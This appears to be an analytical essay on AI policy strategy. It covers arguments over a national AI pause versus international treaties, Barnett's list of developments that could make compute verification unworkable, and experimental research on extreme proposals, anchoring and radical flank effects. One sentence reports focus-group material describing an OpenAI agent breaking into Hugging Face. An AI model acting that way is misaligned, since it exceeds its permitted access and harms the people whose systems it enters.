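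His estimate of B depends partly on how quickly the industry could move. The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill would restrict chip exports to slow such a move. Leicht answers that supply chains migrate over time and that other countries could pool the chips they already have. But if rivals needed many years to get around a pause, it would still provide extra time. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that a handful of factories make virtually all high-end AI chips, which suggests that a country hosting the relocated industry would struggle to replace them quickly.

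Leicht considers several replies from pause advocates, including that proposals made now prepare the ground for better ones after an AI disaster or near miss. He accepts this as a reason to build a coalition, but not to choose a harmful bill for it to support. Another reply is that any action is better than heading for catastrophe. This supports a national pause only if the pause lowers the risk, which is the point in dispute.

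Pause advocates' best reply is that a treaty may become impossible while governments wait for a good time to negotiate one. Peter Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that favours halting frontier AI, agrees with Leicht that a country that slows down alone risks falling behind, and that lasting restraint requires countries to inspect one another. But he gives reasons to think the option of a treaty will not last.

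### Limits that loosen and limits that harden

Leicht concedes that a treaty on AI isn't strictly impossible. The philosophers Pablo Gilabert and Holly Lawford-Smith distinguish two kinds of limit on what is politically feasible. Hard limits, such as the laws of logic and nature, rule a proposal out completely. Soft limits, such as a country's economy, institutions and culture, make success less likely when people try, but they can change. A treaty on AI faces mainly soft limits today, so its supporters can try to loosen them. For some technical standards, it's unclear which kind of limit applies. Nobody knows, for example, whether a model that always follows its specification is impossible or just hard to build.

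Barnett's August 2026 paper describes soft limits turning into something close to hard ones. It starts from a draft international agreement that his colleagues at MIRI published in 2025. The agreement would prohibit training runs above a set amount of computing power, move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centers, track new chips from the factory, and restrict research that made the limit easier to evade. Each country could check that the others complied. Barnett then asks what would make such an agreement unworkable.

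He lists 15 developments and rates how hard each would be to reverse. He considers four reversible, three of which are political: the influence of AI companies, the refusal of states to accept inspections, and weak enforcement. He considers five almost impossible to reverse, all of them technical, including more efficient training methods and the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model. If he is right, political will could develop after the means of acting on it were gone.

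More efficient training could cause this. A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train. Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If those rates held, a model that now needs 100,000 chips could be trained on a single one after about ten and a half years at the low rate, and in under three at the high rate. This extrapolation is crude, since efficiency gains could slow and chips will improve. But the agreement would fail well before training needed only one chip, because inspectors can find a data center with 100,000 chips far more easily than thousands of small offices with 20 each.

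A dangerous model would be a problem even if nobody released it. The largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and training leaves copies on many machines. A government that deleted its model could not prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy. The model could also run on a few chips, so inspectors would have to watch small computers as well as large ones.

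Barnett admits that nobody knows where the point of no return lies, and concludes that governments should act early. The same uncertainty makes his claim hard to test, because a sceptic can always say there is still time. But the claim does affect the calculation. If the chance of reaching 90 through step B is 40% now and shrinks by a quarter each year, it falls below the required 27% within two years. A government that took step A first, intending to return to B later, might find that it was too late.

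Barnett recommends steps much smaller than a national halt with no treaty, which is Leicht's worst outcome. He chooses them by working backwards from the agreement. Inspectors would need to know where the chips are, so governments should start tracking them now and require new chips to report their location. Smaller buyers should rent computing power from large data centers rather than own chips. Governments should keep chipmaking equipment out of countries that are unlikely to accept inspections, and pay for research on monitoring. The United States and China could begin by exchanging information about their data centers and their models' abilities.

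The list also includes mandatory reporting, whistleblower protections and possibly outside audits, all of which Leicht wants too. On those measures, the ideal adds nothing to a direct comparison of the options. But someone choosing between an audit bill and voluntary commitments would have no reason to think of the steps on chips, which become urgent only for someone who might one day want the agreement. Those steps are the best support in the AI debate for Simmons's view that an ideal helps people choose the next step.

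These measures also partly avoid Gaus's objection, because they impose a small burden compared with a halt and are useful for other purposes. Barnett argues that the monitoring needed to slow or steer AI is largely the same as the monitoring needed to stop it. He concedes that the measures matter less to a government satisfied with liability rules or company safety reports, so their value depends on how likely it is that anyone will want strict control later.

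In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, described four plans, labelled A to D, for different amounts of political will, instead of working backwards from one ideal. Plan A assumes enough will for a strong international agreement and a long slowdown. Plan B assumes that the US government will help its companies gain a lead over foreign rivals that they can use for safety work. Plan C assumes that only the leading company is willing to give up its lead. Plan D assumes that a small group of worried employees works inside a company that mostly doesn't share their concern.

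This design accounts for the theorem of the second best. The employees in Plan D can't carry out part of a treaty, and the most useful thing for them to do may not appear in Plan A at all. Plan A still shows what more political will could achieve, which is a reason to try to create that will.

### The ideal as a veto

People can also use an ideal to reject every law that falls short of it. *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many* (2025), a commentary by the law professor Peter Salib republished by the Institute for Law & AI, criticises legal scholars and policy writers for doing this. They accept that AI could cause a disaster and want targeted rules against it, but they opposed the bills on offer in California and New York. Their ideal was a clear, uniform federal law.

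New York's RAISE Act was then awaiting the governor's signature. It would require developers that spend at least $100 million on training to publish a safety plan and take appropriate precautions against disasters that kill more than 100 people or do over $1 billion in damage. Critics objected that words such as "appropriate" were vague, that the state's attorney general lacked the resources to enforce the law well, and that fines would hurt small companies more than large ones.

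Salib doesn't dispute these criticisms, but he thinks they apply to nearly every law, since all laws contain some vague terms and all regulators have limited budgets. He argues that rejecting a bill makes sense only if the critic can describe a better one and has reason to expect the legislature to offer it. He saw no such prospect in Congress and considered the average AI bill much worse than RAISE, so he thought blocking RAISE would probably lead to a worse law or none. Congress had passed no frontier AI law by December 2026, which fits his forecast so far.

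Using the earlier numbers, suppose a critic vetoes step A, worth 50, and stays at 40 in the hope of a law worth 90. The veto is worthwhile only if the chance of getting that law is above 20%, or above 27% if failure brings a worse law, worth 30, half the time. Even these thresholds assume that accepting A would rule out the better law. Salib points out that Congress could still override a state law later if badly written ones spread, and in that case refusing A gains nothing.

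A weak law can prevent a better one from passing, for instance by persuading the public that the problem is solved, and a veto may then be reasonable. The RAISE critics' argument depended on a better law having a realistic chance. Leicht's objection to a national pause doesn't depend on a better alternative, because he thinks a pause would leave the world worse off than no law at all.

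## Experiments on extreme policy proposals and public support

Political scientists have run survey experiments on extreme proposals about immigration, welfare and other long-running issues, and the extreme option slightly increased support for the moderate one. Nobody appears to have run such an experiment on AI.

### Adding an extreme option

The political scientist Gabor Simonovits ran six such survey experiments for *Centrist by Comparison* (2017). He called a policy extreme if it was far from anything mainstream politicians supported at the time. Every respondent saw a moderate liberal policy and a moderate conservative one. Some also saw an extreme policy on one side, and in the last study some saw extreme policies on both sides. Reason magazine's *How Political Extremism Sways Presidential Elections and Public Policy* describes the options on four issues.

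| Issue | Extreme liberal | Moderate liberal | Moderate conservative | Extreme conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | No limits | Somewhat easier | Somewhat harder | Banned |
| Welfare | Radical increase | Slight increase | Slight decrease | Abolished |
| Abortion | Always legal | Legal in most cases | Illegal in most cases | Banned |
| Federal minimum wage | $15.10 | $10.10 | Stays at $7.25 | $5.10 |

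About 4,000 people took part, some through Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks and others through the polling firm YouGov. Those who saw an extreme option rated the moderate policy on the same side as more centrist and were more likely to prefer it to the moderate policy on the other side. For example, after reading a proposal to abolish welfare, people were more likely to see a slight cut as closer to the centre than a slight increase. According to Reason, the effects were relatively small. Their size varied between the samples, possibly because the Amazon samples contained too many liberals or because those respondents paid more attention.

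In the first four experiments, respondents also placed themselves on the scale they used to rate the policies, and their own positions did not change. Support can still change, as a hypothetical example shows. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 100, a voter at 50 places the moderate liberal policy at 28 and the moderate conservative one at 70. She prefers the conservative policy because it is 20 points from her position and the liberal one is 22. If an extreme liberal proposal leads her to place the moderate liberal policy at 34, it is now only 16 points away, and she switches to it without having changed her mind about the issue. A voter at 10 prefers the liberal policy before and after. Simonovits therefore expected no effect in a sample made up entirely of people with extreme views.

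This supports the tactical version of the Overton window. It provides little evidence about persuasion, the mechanism Overton himself proposed, because respondents read the extreme policy without any sustained argument for it.

The way support was measured also limits what the result means for legislation. Respondents chose between two moderate policies, and someone who prefers a slight increase in welfare to a slight cut may want neither. Congress can reject an audit bill and leave the law unchanged. The minimum wage experiment comes closer to that choice, because its moderate conservative option was to keep the existing $7.25 minimum.

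Opponents of regulation can use the same effect against Sanders's allies by making an extreme proposal of their own. On the invented scale used earlier, a ban at 120 moved the midpoint from 40 to 60, which favoured audits. A counterproposal at −40, such as a bill to cancel the state AI laws already in force, would move the midpoint back to 40.

Contrast can change how people see politicians as well as policies. Waismel-Manor and Simonovits (2017), in *The Interdependence of Perceived Ideological Positions*, report three experiments in surveys taken before the 2009 and 2015 Israeli elections. They varied which candidates or parties respondents had to consider. Voters saw a candidate as more centrist when a more extreme one appeared on the same side. Politicians have records and reputations, which should make views of them harder to shift than views of a one-line policy, so the result makes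 the contrast effect more believable. However, the result is about how voters saw the candidates, and a candidate can look more centrist without gaining votes.

### Numbers as anchors

Contrast with an extreme proposal makes a moderate one look milder, while an anchor, the first number people hear, changes how much they ask for. In the best-known demonstration of anchoring, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman rigged a wheel of fortune to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. Those who saw 65 gave higher answers than those who saw 10.

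Political scientists tried the same thing with policies in American surveys in 2012, 2015 and 2018. They first asked respondents to type 10 or 65 into a box, supposedly to check the survey's accuracy, and then to state what a policy should be. The arbitrary number made almost no difference. The median respondent wanted a minimum wage of $10 and a cigarette tax of $2 whichever number they had typed. Of the five questions in the 2012 survey, only one, about undocumented immigrants, showed a statistically significant effect. That effect did not reappear in 2018, when the numbers ranged from 5 to 95.

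Numbers taken from a real law or presented as a proposal had large effects.

| Question | Low number shown | Median answer | High number shown | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting period to buy a gun | 3 days | 7 days | 20 days | 21 days |
| Border tax on companies that move jobs abroad | 5% | 5% | 35% | About 35% |
| Fine for testing cosmetics on animals | $500 | $1,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
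| Cigarette tax | $0.17 | $1.00 | $4.35 | About $5.00 |
| Prison term for murder | 2 years | 25 years | 100 years | 100 years |

The first three were proposals, and the last two used numbers from existing laws. The two prison terms differed by a factor of 50 but the answers by only a factor of four, presumably because few people want a murderer released after two years, whatever the survey mentions. But with the border tax, the answers followed the numbers completely. Anchors may have the most influence when people have little idea what the right number is, as is true of much of AI policy. Few voters can have a settled view on how large the fine should be for hiding a safety incident, or how much a company should have to spend on training before a law applies to it.

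Party labels barely weakened the effect. The researchers told some respondents that the number came from Democrats or Republicans, and the median answers stayed close to the anchors. In the 2012 gas tax experiment, a label from the opposing party even strengthened the effect of the high number. But the labels were generic, and the researchers thought a named leader such as President Trump might provoke a stronger reaction. That caveat may apply to the superintelligence ban, which carries Sanders's name.

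An extreme AI proposal that works as an anchor may not help the moderate one. Someone who has heard about a 20-day wait for a gun and now wants 21 days will probably find a 3-day wait too weak. Similarly, a call for a ten-year pause might make voters want a two-year pause rather than make them happier with audits. That would be a success for people who want stricter rules, but it would do little for the sponsor of an audit bill who needs votes now.

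These results apply more directly to the length of a pause, the size of a fine or a limit on computing power than to a ban, which has no number attached. The experiments also used fairly realistic numbers. Trump had called for the 35% border tax, and none of the experiments tested a ten-year wait for a gun. An absurd number might have less effect, as the arbitrary numbers did.

Legislators can also ignore an anchor. The question about animal testing came from a California bill that originally proposed a $500 fine, but the fine was $5,000 by the time the bill became law.

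### Exaggerated arguments

One recent study points towards backlash. *The psychology of paradoxical thinking* (Dolan, 2026) describes three experiments by Daniella Yaffe, Omer Kochav and Uri Lifshin on attitudes to prostitution. Participants read short articles that gave the same facts, including the psychological harm that people in prostitution report, but drew different conclusions. One article argued that prostitution should be allowed because it gives women easy money. A more extreme one argued that it should continue because men enjoy it. Another called for an end to prostitution because of the harm. Participants then described their attitudes and said whether they would sign a fictitious petition to make prostitution illegal.

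In the first experiment, with 231 Reddit users, the easy-money article left people less favourable to prostitution than either a neutral article or the one opposing it. The more extreme article made no reliable difference. In the second, with 103 Israelis, the extreme article reduced favourable attitudes, rather than the easy-money one. The third experiment, with 97 people, compared only the extreme article and the opposing one. Among those who read the extreme article, the people who disagreed with it most had the least favourable attitudes to prostitution and were more likely to sign the petition.

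The researchers interpret this as evidence that rejecting an absurd argument changes people's minds, but the experiment didn't randomly assign disagreement, and people who already disliked prostitution would also disagree most with an article praising it. In the first two experiments, neither article in favour directly changed how many people were willing to sign. The claimed effect on signing is indirect, through people's attitudes, and the samples were small after the researchers excluded many people for failing attention checks. The study makes backlash plausible but doesn't show how common it is or which messages cause it.

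The prostitution study also tested an absurd argument, whereas Simonovits's experiments tested an extreme policy. Both articles in favour defended legal prostitution, and the absurd part was the reason they gave. In AI policy, someone who wants to ban superintelligence because nobody knows how to control it is making an extreme proposal with an ordinary argument. The prostitution study is instead a warning about defending a mild proposal, such as annual audits, with the absurd claim that chatbots will otherwise kill everyone by the end of the year.

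The researchers who developed the technique define it more narrowly, as exaggerating a view that the audience already holds. *The Paradoxical Thinking 'Sweet Spot'* (Hameiri, Idan and colleagues, 2020) tested it on 201 Jewish Israelis who had disagreed with an editorial supporting health care for asylum seekers. A week later, each read one of four articles arguing that Israel should expel the asylum seekers. The mildest mentioned possible harm to the economy, while the most extreme called the asylum seekers a cancer. The second most extreme article made people with strong moral convictions on the issue more willing to reconsider their view than the milder ones did. The most extreme article was equally surprising and threatening, but people disagreed with it so strongly that they dismissed it.

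By this account, exaggerated warnings about AI are most likely to put off people who already favour strict rules and dislike hearing an absurd version of their own view. Convinced opponents of regulation would probably ignore them. Hameiri and colleagues found earlier that strongly committed people disregard extreme messages that contradict their views. An advocate could therefore lose supporters without noticing any reaction from opponents.

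### From surveys to the AI debate

In all these experiments, people encountered the extreme message once or a few times, usually in a single sitting, and the effects of such brief exposure can fade. In *Increasing the acceptability of carbon taxation*, Fang and Innocenti showed 2,688 Americans videos about a carbon tax. Some videos explained the policy, some corrected false beliefs about what other people thought and did about the climate, and some did both. Support rose at first but fell back after several months, although the combined video produced a lasting reduction of more than 20% in strong opposition. Those videos gave reasons, and a bare mention of an extreme option may have a less lasting effect.

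Reason suggests that campaigners who keep pushing an issue might achieve much more than the small effects Simonovits's surveys found from a single mention. That is possible, but the surveys didn't test it. The range principle implies that a tenth mention of the same ban should add little. Repetition might still keep the ban in mind when voters think about audits, or persuade some of them that the ban is a good idea.

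The surveys also leave out the political opposition that a real proposal meets. They list the extreme option without a sponsor, and nobody uses it to attack the moderate one. In Congress, an opponent of audits can call them the first step towards Sanders's ban. The forum writer tlevin, in *tlevin's shortform*, thinks AI safety advocates rely too much on the Overton window and overlook how radical proposals can make their allies and ideas look unreasonable. He prefers small reforms that are hard to reverse and that leave less to ask for next time. He says he knows of little systematic evidence on either side. Simonovits's results don't address his concern, because an experiment can't show damage to allies when its policies have no sponsors. Experiments that describe radical and moderate activist groups come closer to testing it.

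The public response to a real proposal also shows people what others think. Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin (2017), in *From Extreme to Mainstream*, found that Donald Trump's rise in popularity and eventual victory made people more willing to express xenophobic views in public. An extreme AI proposal that attracted visible support might similarly embolden people who had privately agreed with it to say so. A survey that only lists a ban among the options can't produce this effect, so it may understate the effect of a successful campaign, and it would also miss the effect of a humiliating defeat.

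Most of Simonovits's respondents would have known the issues, and they could judge the options on a familiar left–right scale. AI fits that scale less well. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), who surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, describe AI as not yet strongly polarizing in advanced democracies. Voters' opinions on AI may therefore be easier to change, but voters may also be less likely to place a ban and an audit law on the same scale, which a contrast effect requires.

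There may also be few people left to win over. The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI* reports an Annenberg Public Policy Center poll in which 65% of Americans, including 53% of Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. If most voters already prefer an audit law to nothing, making it seem slightly milder won't change their choice. Seeming milder could matter more for licensing or other stricter rules that divide voters.

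Legislators may react differently from voters. *Replication data for public and expert preferences in survey experiments* (2025) accompanies a study that gave the same survey experiments about war to ordinary Americans and State Department employees. The employees were more opposed to attacking other democracies and had stronger preferences about war and peace overall. If members of Congress and their staff also hold firmer views on AI than the public does, contrast with an extreme proposal should shift their views less. The proposal would then influence them mainly through pressure from voters, donors and lobbyists, which survey experiments don't measure.

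### The missing AI experiment

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have shown people a proposal for an AI pause or a superintelligence ban and then measured their support for a more moderate AI rule, though several studies come close.

AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters, found that most supported measures for the safe deployment of AI rather than a ban or no rules. A contrast effect would produce this result, since safe deployment sits between the other two options. But voters may simply like the middle policy and would have chosen it even if the survey had never mentioned a ban. Separating the two explanations would require a comparison with people who weren't shown the ban option.

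*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) reports a survey that asked the same people about slowing AI development and about banning smarter-than-human AI. Even if people who favour one tend to favour the other, fear of AI could explain both answers. A survey like this could provide the missing experiment at almost no cost by asking a random half of respondents about a ban first, to test whether considering a ban changes support for slowing development.

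Researchers have also tested ways of changing views on AI that don't rely on an extreme policy. *Unveiling the American Public Opinion on AI Moratorium* compared people's views on a pause before and after they saw media coverage of AI. Support for a government-enforced pause rose in every group except the one that saw Fox News, but this was support for the pause itself, not for a milder rule that might seem more acceptable beside it.

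In focus groups for Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), participants at first treated warnings of catastrophe as conjecture, but found them much more convincing once the script described how an OpenAI agent had broken into Hugging Face. The warnings led up to a call for regulation, so the focus groups tested reactions to a frightening argument and a real incident rather than to a radical demand.

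Other experiments show that opinion on AI rules can shift in either direction. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) found that positive messages about AI's effect on the environment lowered support for regulation among 2,142 Americans. Social Europe's *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (2026) describes an 11-country survey in which demand for strict rules on workplace AI fell sharply when respondents read that AI would create jobs as well as eliminate them. Since voters' views depend this much on how AI is described, a proposed ban may also affect them, though these results don't indicate in which direction.

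A direct test would ask everyone to choose between an audit law and the status quo. Participants would be randomly assigned to groups, with the first reading nothing about a superintelligence ban and the second reading a mention of one before choosing. A third group could read that Sanders had proposed the ban, and a fourth could also read an opponent's claim that audits would lead to it. If support for audits rose in the second group and fell in the fourth, this would show that mentioning the ban makes audits more appealing by contrast, but that opponents can easily overcome the effect. Asking the same people again months later would show whether either change lasted.

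Such an experiment would need to be large. If half of voters already support audits, detecting a rise of 5 percentage points with 80% reliability takes about 1,600 people in each group, and detecting a rise of 2 points takes almost 10,000. A survey the size of AIPI's, split in half, would reliably detect only a change of at least about 9 points. A single mention of a ban that many respondents will already have heard about seems unlikely to change support that much.

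## Studies of radical and moderate groups in the same movement

Since the 1980s, sociologists have studied whether radical groups help or hurt their moderate allies. This influence, good or bad, is called the radical flank effect. Surveys that ask about policies without naming their sponsors can't measure it. Most of the research concerns the civil rights, animal rights and climate movements. A group can be radical in its demands or its behavior, and the difference matters a great deal for AI.

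### Donations to civil rights organisations

The sociologist Herbert Haines gave the effect its name in a 1984 study of outside donations to American civil rights organisations. Many people believed that Black militancy had caused a white backlash that hurt the whole movement. If so, donations to moderate groups should have fallen as the militants became prominent.

Haines extended the study in a 1988 book, in which he ranked seven organisations from the most moderate (the National Urban League) to the most radical (the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee) and tracked their outside income from 1952 to 1970. The moderates' income generally rose from 1957, according to Morgan's 1990 review of the book, *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*. The two most radical groups lost income after 1965. Donations to the movement grew five- to sevenfold around the early 1960s, and the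 moderates received more of the new money than the radicals did, according to Waging Nonviolence's *Radical tactics are likely to help the climate movement, not hurt it* (2022).

Haines also credited the radicals with helping to pass the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Voting Rights Act of 1965. Both laws met demands that moderate groups had made for years, and Congress passed them during a racial crisis. He concluded that officials who had to choose between moderate and radical demands chose the moderate ones.

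Morgan notes that Haines had to estimate or leave out 46% of the income figures. The figures for the moderates, which matter most for the theory, were more complete. Morgan also objects that Haines credited the Black Panthers and Black Muslims with making moderates more acceptable but left both groups out of his income analysis.

Even complete records would not show what caused the donations. News of police attacks on marchers could have increased both militancy and giving. Some donors also had their own reasons to prefer moderates. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, the Ford Foundation's largest civil rights grants of the late 1960s went to the National Urban League and the NAACP, both moderate groups. The Center says the foundation preferred established organisations working in education and law. The foundation might have chosen the same groups even if the militants had never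 existed, though it might have given less.

The moderates' success could also be the cause of radical tactics rather than the result. A group that is losing attention and support to a moderate rival may turn to radical tactics as a last resort, as Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) point out in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*.

Comparing places instead of years doesn't remove the difficulty. A 2018 study found that white people held more liberal views on race in counties that had seen civil rights protests in the early 1960s. It left out college education, which predicts both protest and liberal views, according to Biggs, Barrie and Andrews (2020), in *Did Local Civil Rights Protest Liberalize Whites’ Racial Attitudes?*

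### Radical tactics and radical demands

Simpson and colleagues avoided these problems with two online experiments on 2,772 people. Each participant read about two groups in the same movement. The researchers randomly varied whether the first group had a moderate or radical agenda and whether it used peaceful or radical tactics. Everyone read the same description of the second group, which was moderate, so any difference in support for it had to come from what people had read about the first.

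The first experiment, with 1,116 people, concerned two animal rights groups, and varied the goals and tactics of the first. That group wanted either better conditions on factory farms or a complete end to eating animals. It either held marches and teach-ins, or blocked traffic, threw animal blood and entrails over delivery trucks, and sometimes advocated violence against farmers. The second group was moderate and demonstrated against cruelty. Average support for the moderate group was 5.25 on a seven-point scale when the first group used radical tactics and 5.01 when the first group was peaceful.

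The second experiment, with 1,656 people, was about the climate. The researchers preregistered it by publishing their hypotheses and methods before collecting data. The first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all use of fossil fuels within one year. Its radical tactics were damaging fossil fuel companies' property and throwing stones and bottles at employees' cars. Support for the moderate group was 73.15 out of 100 when the first group used radical tactics and 69.31 when it used peaceful ones. People were also more willing to sign the moderate group's petition or attend its events when the first group used radical tactics.

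These are small effects, each about 0.14 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). They did not depend on political party.

The radical agenda had no reliable effect on support for the moderate group. Averaged over both kinds of tactics, support in the animal rights experiment was about 5.15 when the other group had a radical agenda and 5.11 when it had a moderate one. In the climate experiment, the averages were about 71.5 and 71.0. Support in the four versions of each experiment was as follows.

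| First group's tactics | First group's agenda | Support for the moderate animal rights group (out of 7) | Support for the moderate climate group (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peaceful | Moderate | 4.90 | 68.44 |
| Peaceful | Radical | 5.12 | 70.19 |
| Radical | Moderate | 5.32 | 73.52 |
| Radical | Radical | 5.17 | 72.80 |

This is the most important result for AI in the research on radical flanks, because an unattainable standard is an agenda. The radical climate group's demand was also unattainable, since no large economy could give up fossil fuels within a year. Sanders and Casar are pursuing their ban peacefully, so the table's second row most closely matches their case. Support for the moderates is slightly higher in that row than in the first, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

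The experiments could have missed a real effect of a radical agenda. Each version had only about 280 readers in the first experiment and 410 in the second, so an effect half the size of the one from tactics would probably have gone undetected. The tactics were also a stronger treatment. Climate participants rated the radical tactics 46 points more radical than the peaceful ones, but the radical agenda only 26 points more radical than the moderate one, so a more shocking agenda might have had an effect.

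In the animal rights experiment, the radical agenda cut support for the group that held it from 4.46 to 2.53, about twice the drop that radical tactics caused. Support for the moderates did not measurably rise or fall. The lack of a fall counts against the critics' claim that a radical demand discredits moderates by association.

Simpson and colleagues suspect that tactics matter more than agendas because tactics are things a group has done, whereas groups word their agendas to look good. A bill in Congress may count as more of an action than a mission statement, but nobody has tested that.

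Radical tactics appear to help the moderate group through contrast. After reading about stone-throwing, people saw the moderate climate group's own tactics as less radical, felt more similar to the group and supported it more. There was also slight evidence of assimilation, because the remaining effect of radical tactics on support for the moderate group was negative once the researchers controlled for how popular participants thought the group was with other people.

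The study's set-up made contrast more likely because people read about the two groups in quick succession and nobody tried to link them. The researchers expect that opponents could shrink or even reverse the benefit by persuading the public that the two groups were one. An opponent of audits could try this by treating every AI safety group as part of Sanders's campaign.

### Attempts to find the effect again

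In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024) report two similar experiments, which they ran before Simpson and colleagues had published theirs. Participants read an invented newspaper article about two protest groups. Depending on the version, both groups were peaceful, both were violent, or one was peaceful and the other violent.

In the first study, 485 people in Britain were told about a university that had cut its environmentally friendly catering. One protest group demonstrated peacefully. Support for that group was 3.36 out of 7 when a second group was also peaceful, and 4.12 when the second group harassed people and injured a security guard. The difference is half a standard deviation, more than three times the effect that Simpson and colleagues found.

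The second study described anti-fracking protests to 455 Americans. Support for the peaceful group rose only from 3.56 to 3.83, which could be chance, and the gain was clear only among people who already sympathised with environmental causes. The effect on the violent group was clearer. Its support was 2.70 when the other group was also violent and 1.91 when the other group was peaceful.

Dasch and colleagues suggest that the difference may have arisen because the fracking article mentioned that the two groups had once been a single organisation and had split over tactics, while the catering article gave no such history. If so, moderate AI groups that used to work closely with radical ones have less to gain from being compared with them.

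Dasch and colleagues described both groups in one article, and the moderates either looked better by contrast or were not clearly affected. This is some evidence against the worry that a news story covering two AI bills together would make the milder one look worse, as happened with faces shown side by side. But the radical groups in these studies were radical only in their methods, so the studies can't show what a radical demand does.

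*Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports a much larger experiment, a preregistered survey of 8,001 people representative of the French population. Participants read about a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, the blocking of public transport or damage to infrastructure, or were in a control group. The extreme protests did not increase support for a more moderate climate group. They reduced support for the protesters, willingness to join the climate movement and support for climate policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies. These reductions were larger for more extreme protests.

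Sample size is unlikely to explain why the French experiment found no gain for moderates. If the researchers divided participants evenly, each of the five groups had about 1,600 people, enough to detect an effect of 0.14 standard deviations almost every time. The result is a reason not to count on the benefit, which may depend on the country, the protest or how the moderate group is presented.

The fall in policy support is harder to interpret. Earlier research on other movements had found that extreme protest can reduce support for a movement's goals, but three other sets of experiments on climate protest found no such effect. Simpson and colleagues saw no drop in support for climate policies. Jarren Nylund and colleagues gave 511 people in Britain accounts of peaceful or disruptive protests. Disruption lowered support for the activists but raised concern about climate change and willingness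 to act on it, according to Anthropocene's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025). Clara Vandeweerdt found that reading news articles about a Danish motorway blockade or an interrupted snooker match did not change people's concern about the climate or their willingness to act, according to the University of Copenhagen (2025).

Differences in sample size may explain some of this disagreement. An experiment that divides 511 people in two can reliably detect only changes of about a quarter of a standard deviation or more, while the French experiment could detect changes less than half as large. Disruptive protest may reduce policy support by too little for smaller studies to detect, although that would not explain why concern rose in Nylund's study.

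### A motorway blockade and Friends of the Earth

Social Change Lab, a non-profit research organisation, studied a real campaign, whereas experiments describe groups that most participants have never heard of. In November 2022, the British group Just Stop Oil spent a week blocking the M25, the motorway around London, by climbing the gantries above it. YouGov surveyed the same 1,415 people before and after. The share who supported Friends of the Earth, a more moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth.

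The blockade coincided with COP27, a United Nations climate conference, which could have raised support for any environmental group. Just Stop Oil appears to account for only part of the rise. In the survey, average awareness of the group rose by 0.21 points, and each extra point was associated with 0.09 points more support for Friends of the Earth. Multiplying the two gives about 0.02 points, a third of the average rise of 0.06, and even that assumes the awareness caused the support.

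Respondents also overstated what they knew, with about 60% claiming to have heard of an organisation that the researchers had made up. A reader of the study suggested that people who like to seem informed about the environment might claim both to know Just Stop Oil and to support Friends of the Earth. Questioning the same people twice removes the effect of such a habit if it stays constant, but it doesn't rule out that some people learned more about one group and grew fonder of the other because they followed the conference closely.

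Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was not significantly linked to support for climate policies, though the estimate was slightly negative. It was also not linked to willingness to donate to Friends of the Earth, sign its petitions or attend its events. People who already felt distant from Friends of the Earth may have become less favourable to climate policies as they became more aware of Just Stop Oil, but the evidence for this polarisation was weak.

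A moderate group can therefore become more popular even if its policies do not. An AI group that asks for audits might gain supporters because a more radical group exists, without the audit bill gaining any. The new supporters could still help the bill by giving money for lobbying, as the donors Haines studied gave to the NAACP, but the survey found no sign that they would.

People who dislike the protesters don't necessarily turn against the cause either. Social Change Lab polled the public during an earlier Just Stop Oil campaign, in April 2022. By the end, only 18.1% supported the protests, but support for the climate policies Just Stop Oil backed had not fallen, according to an article in Waging Nonviolence by Social Change Lab's head. Willingness to take some form of climate action rose by 1.7 percentage points. The campaign may have gone better because it targeted oil depots rather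 than commuters.

### Why policies and groups may behave differently

Simonovits found that extreme policies helped moderate ones, while Simpson and colleagues found that a radical agenda did not help a moderate group. Both results can be right, because the first study was about policies and the second was about groups.

Simonovits's policies sat on a single scale, such as how much immigration to allow, but the two climate groups' agendas did not. The radical group wanted to end fossil fuels within a year. The moderate group named no date for ending them and wanted to educate the public and help communities manage their infrastructure and natural resources. The range principle predicts no contrast without a shared scale, and the radical agenda barely changed how radical the moderate group's agenda seemed. The moderate group's agenda was rated about 20.6 out of 100 on average beside a radical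 agenda and 21.6 beside a moderate one. The contrast did appear for tactics, which share a scale running from petitions to throwing stones.

The questions also differed. Simonovits's respondents chose between two moderate policies, while Simpson's participants rated one group by itself, and that rating would rise only if they liked the group more.

For AI, this suggests that a proposed ban on superintelligence could help a licensing bill, which restricts the same activity less severely, without making any moderate advocacy group more popular. The proposed ban might help an audit bill less, because voters may not see audits as a milder form of the same restriction.

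Researchers could test this by describing peaceful groups that differ only in how long a pause they want. Half the participants would first read about a group that wants a one-year pause, and the other half about a group that wants 20 years. Everyone would then read about a group that wants six months. If the 20-year demand raised support for the six-month group, the lack of a shared scale would probably explain why Simpson and colleagues found no effect. If it didn't, people may judge groups by what they do. AI protest groups would then change how the public sees their moderate allies mainly through disruption, and the French experiment suggests that disruption can also reduce support for the cause.

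### Extinction Rebellion and Britain's 2050 target

People often cite the protest group Extinction Rebellion as a success for radical climate activism. It demanded that Britain cut its net greenhouse gas emissions to zero by 2025, which was unattainable. In June 2019, two months after the group had blocked parts of central London, Britain adopted a legally binding target of 2050. The timing alone does not show that the group's demand led to this target.

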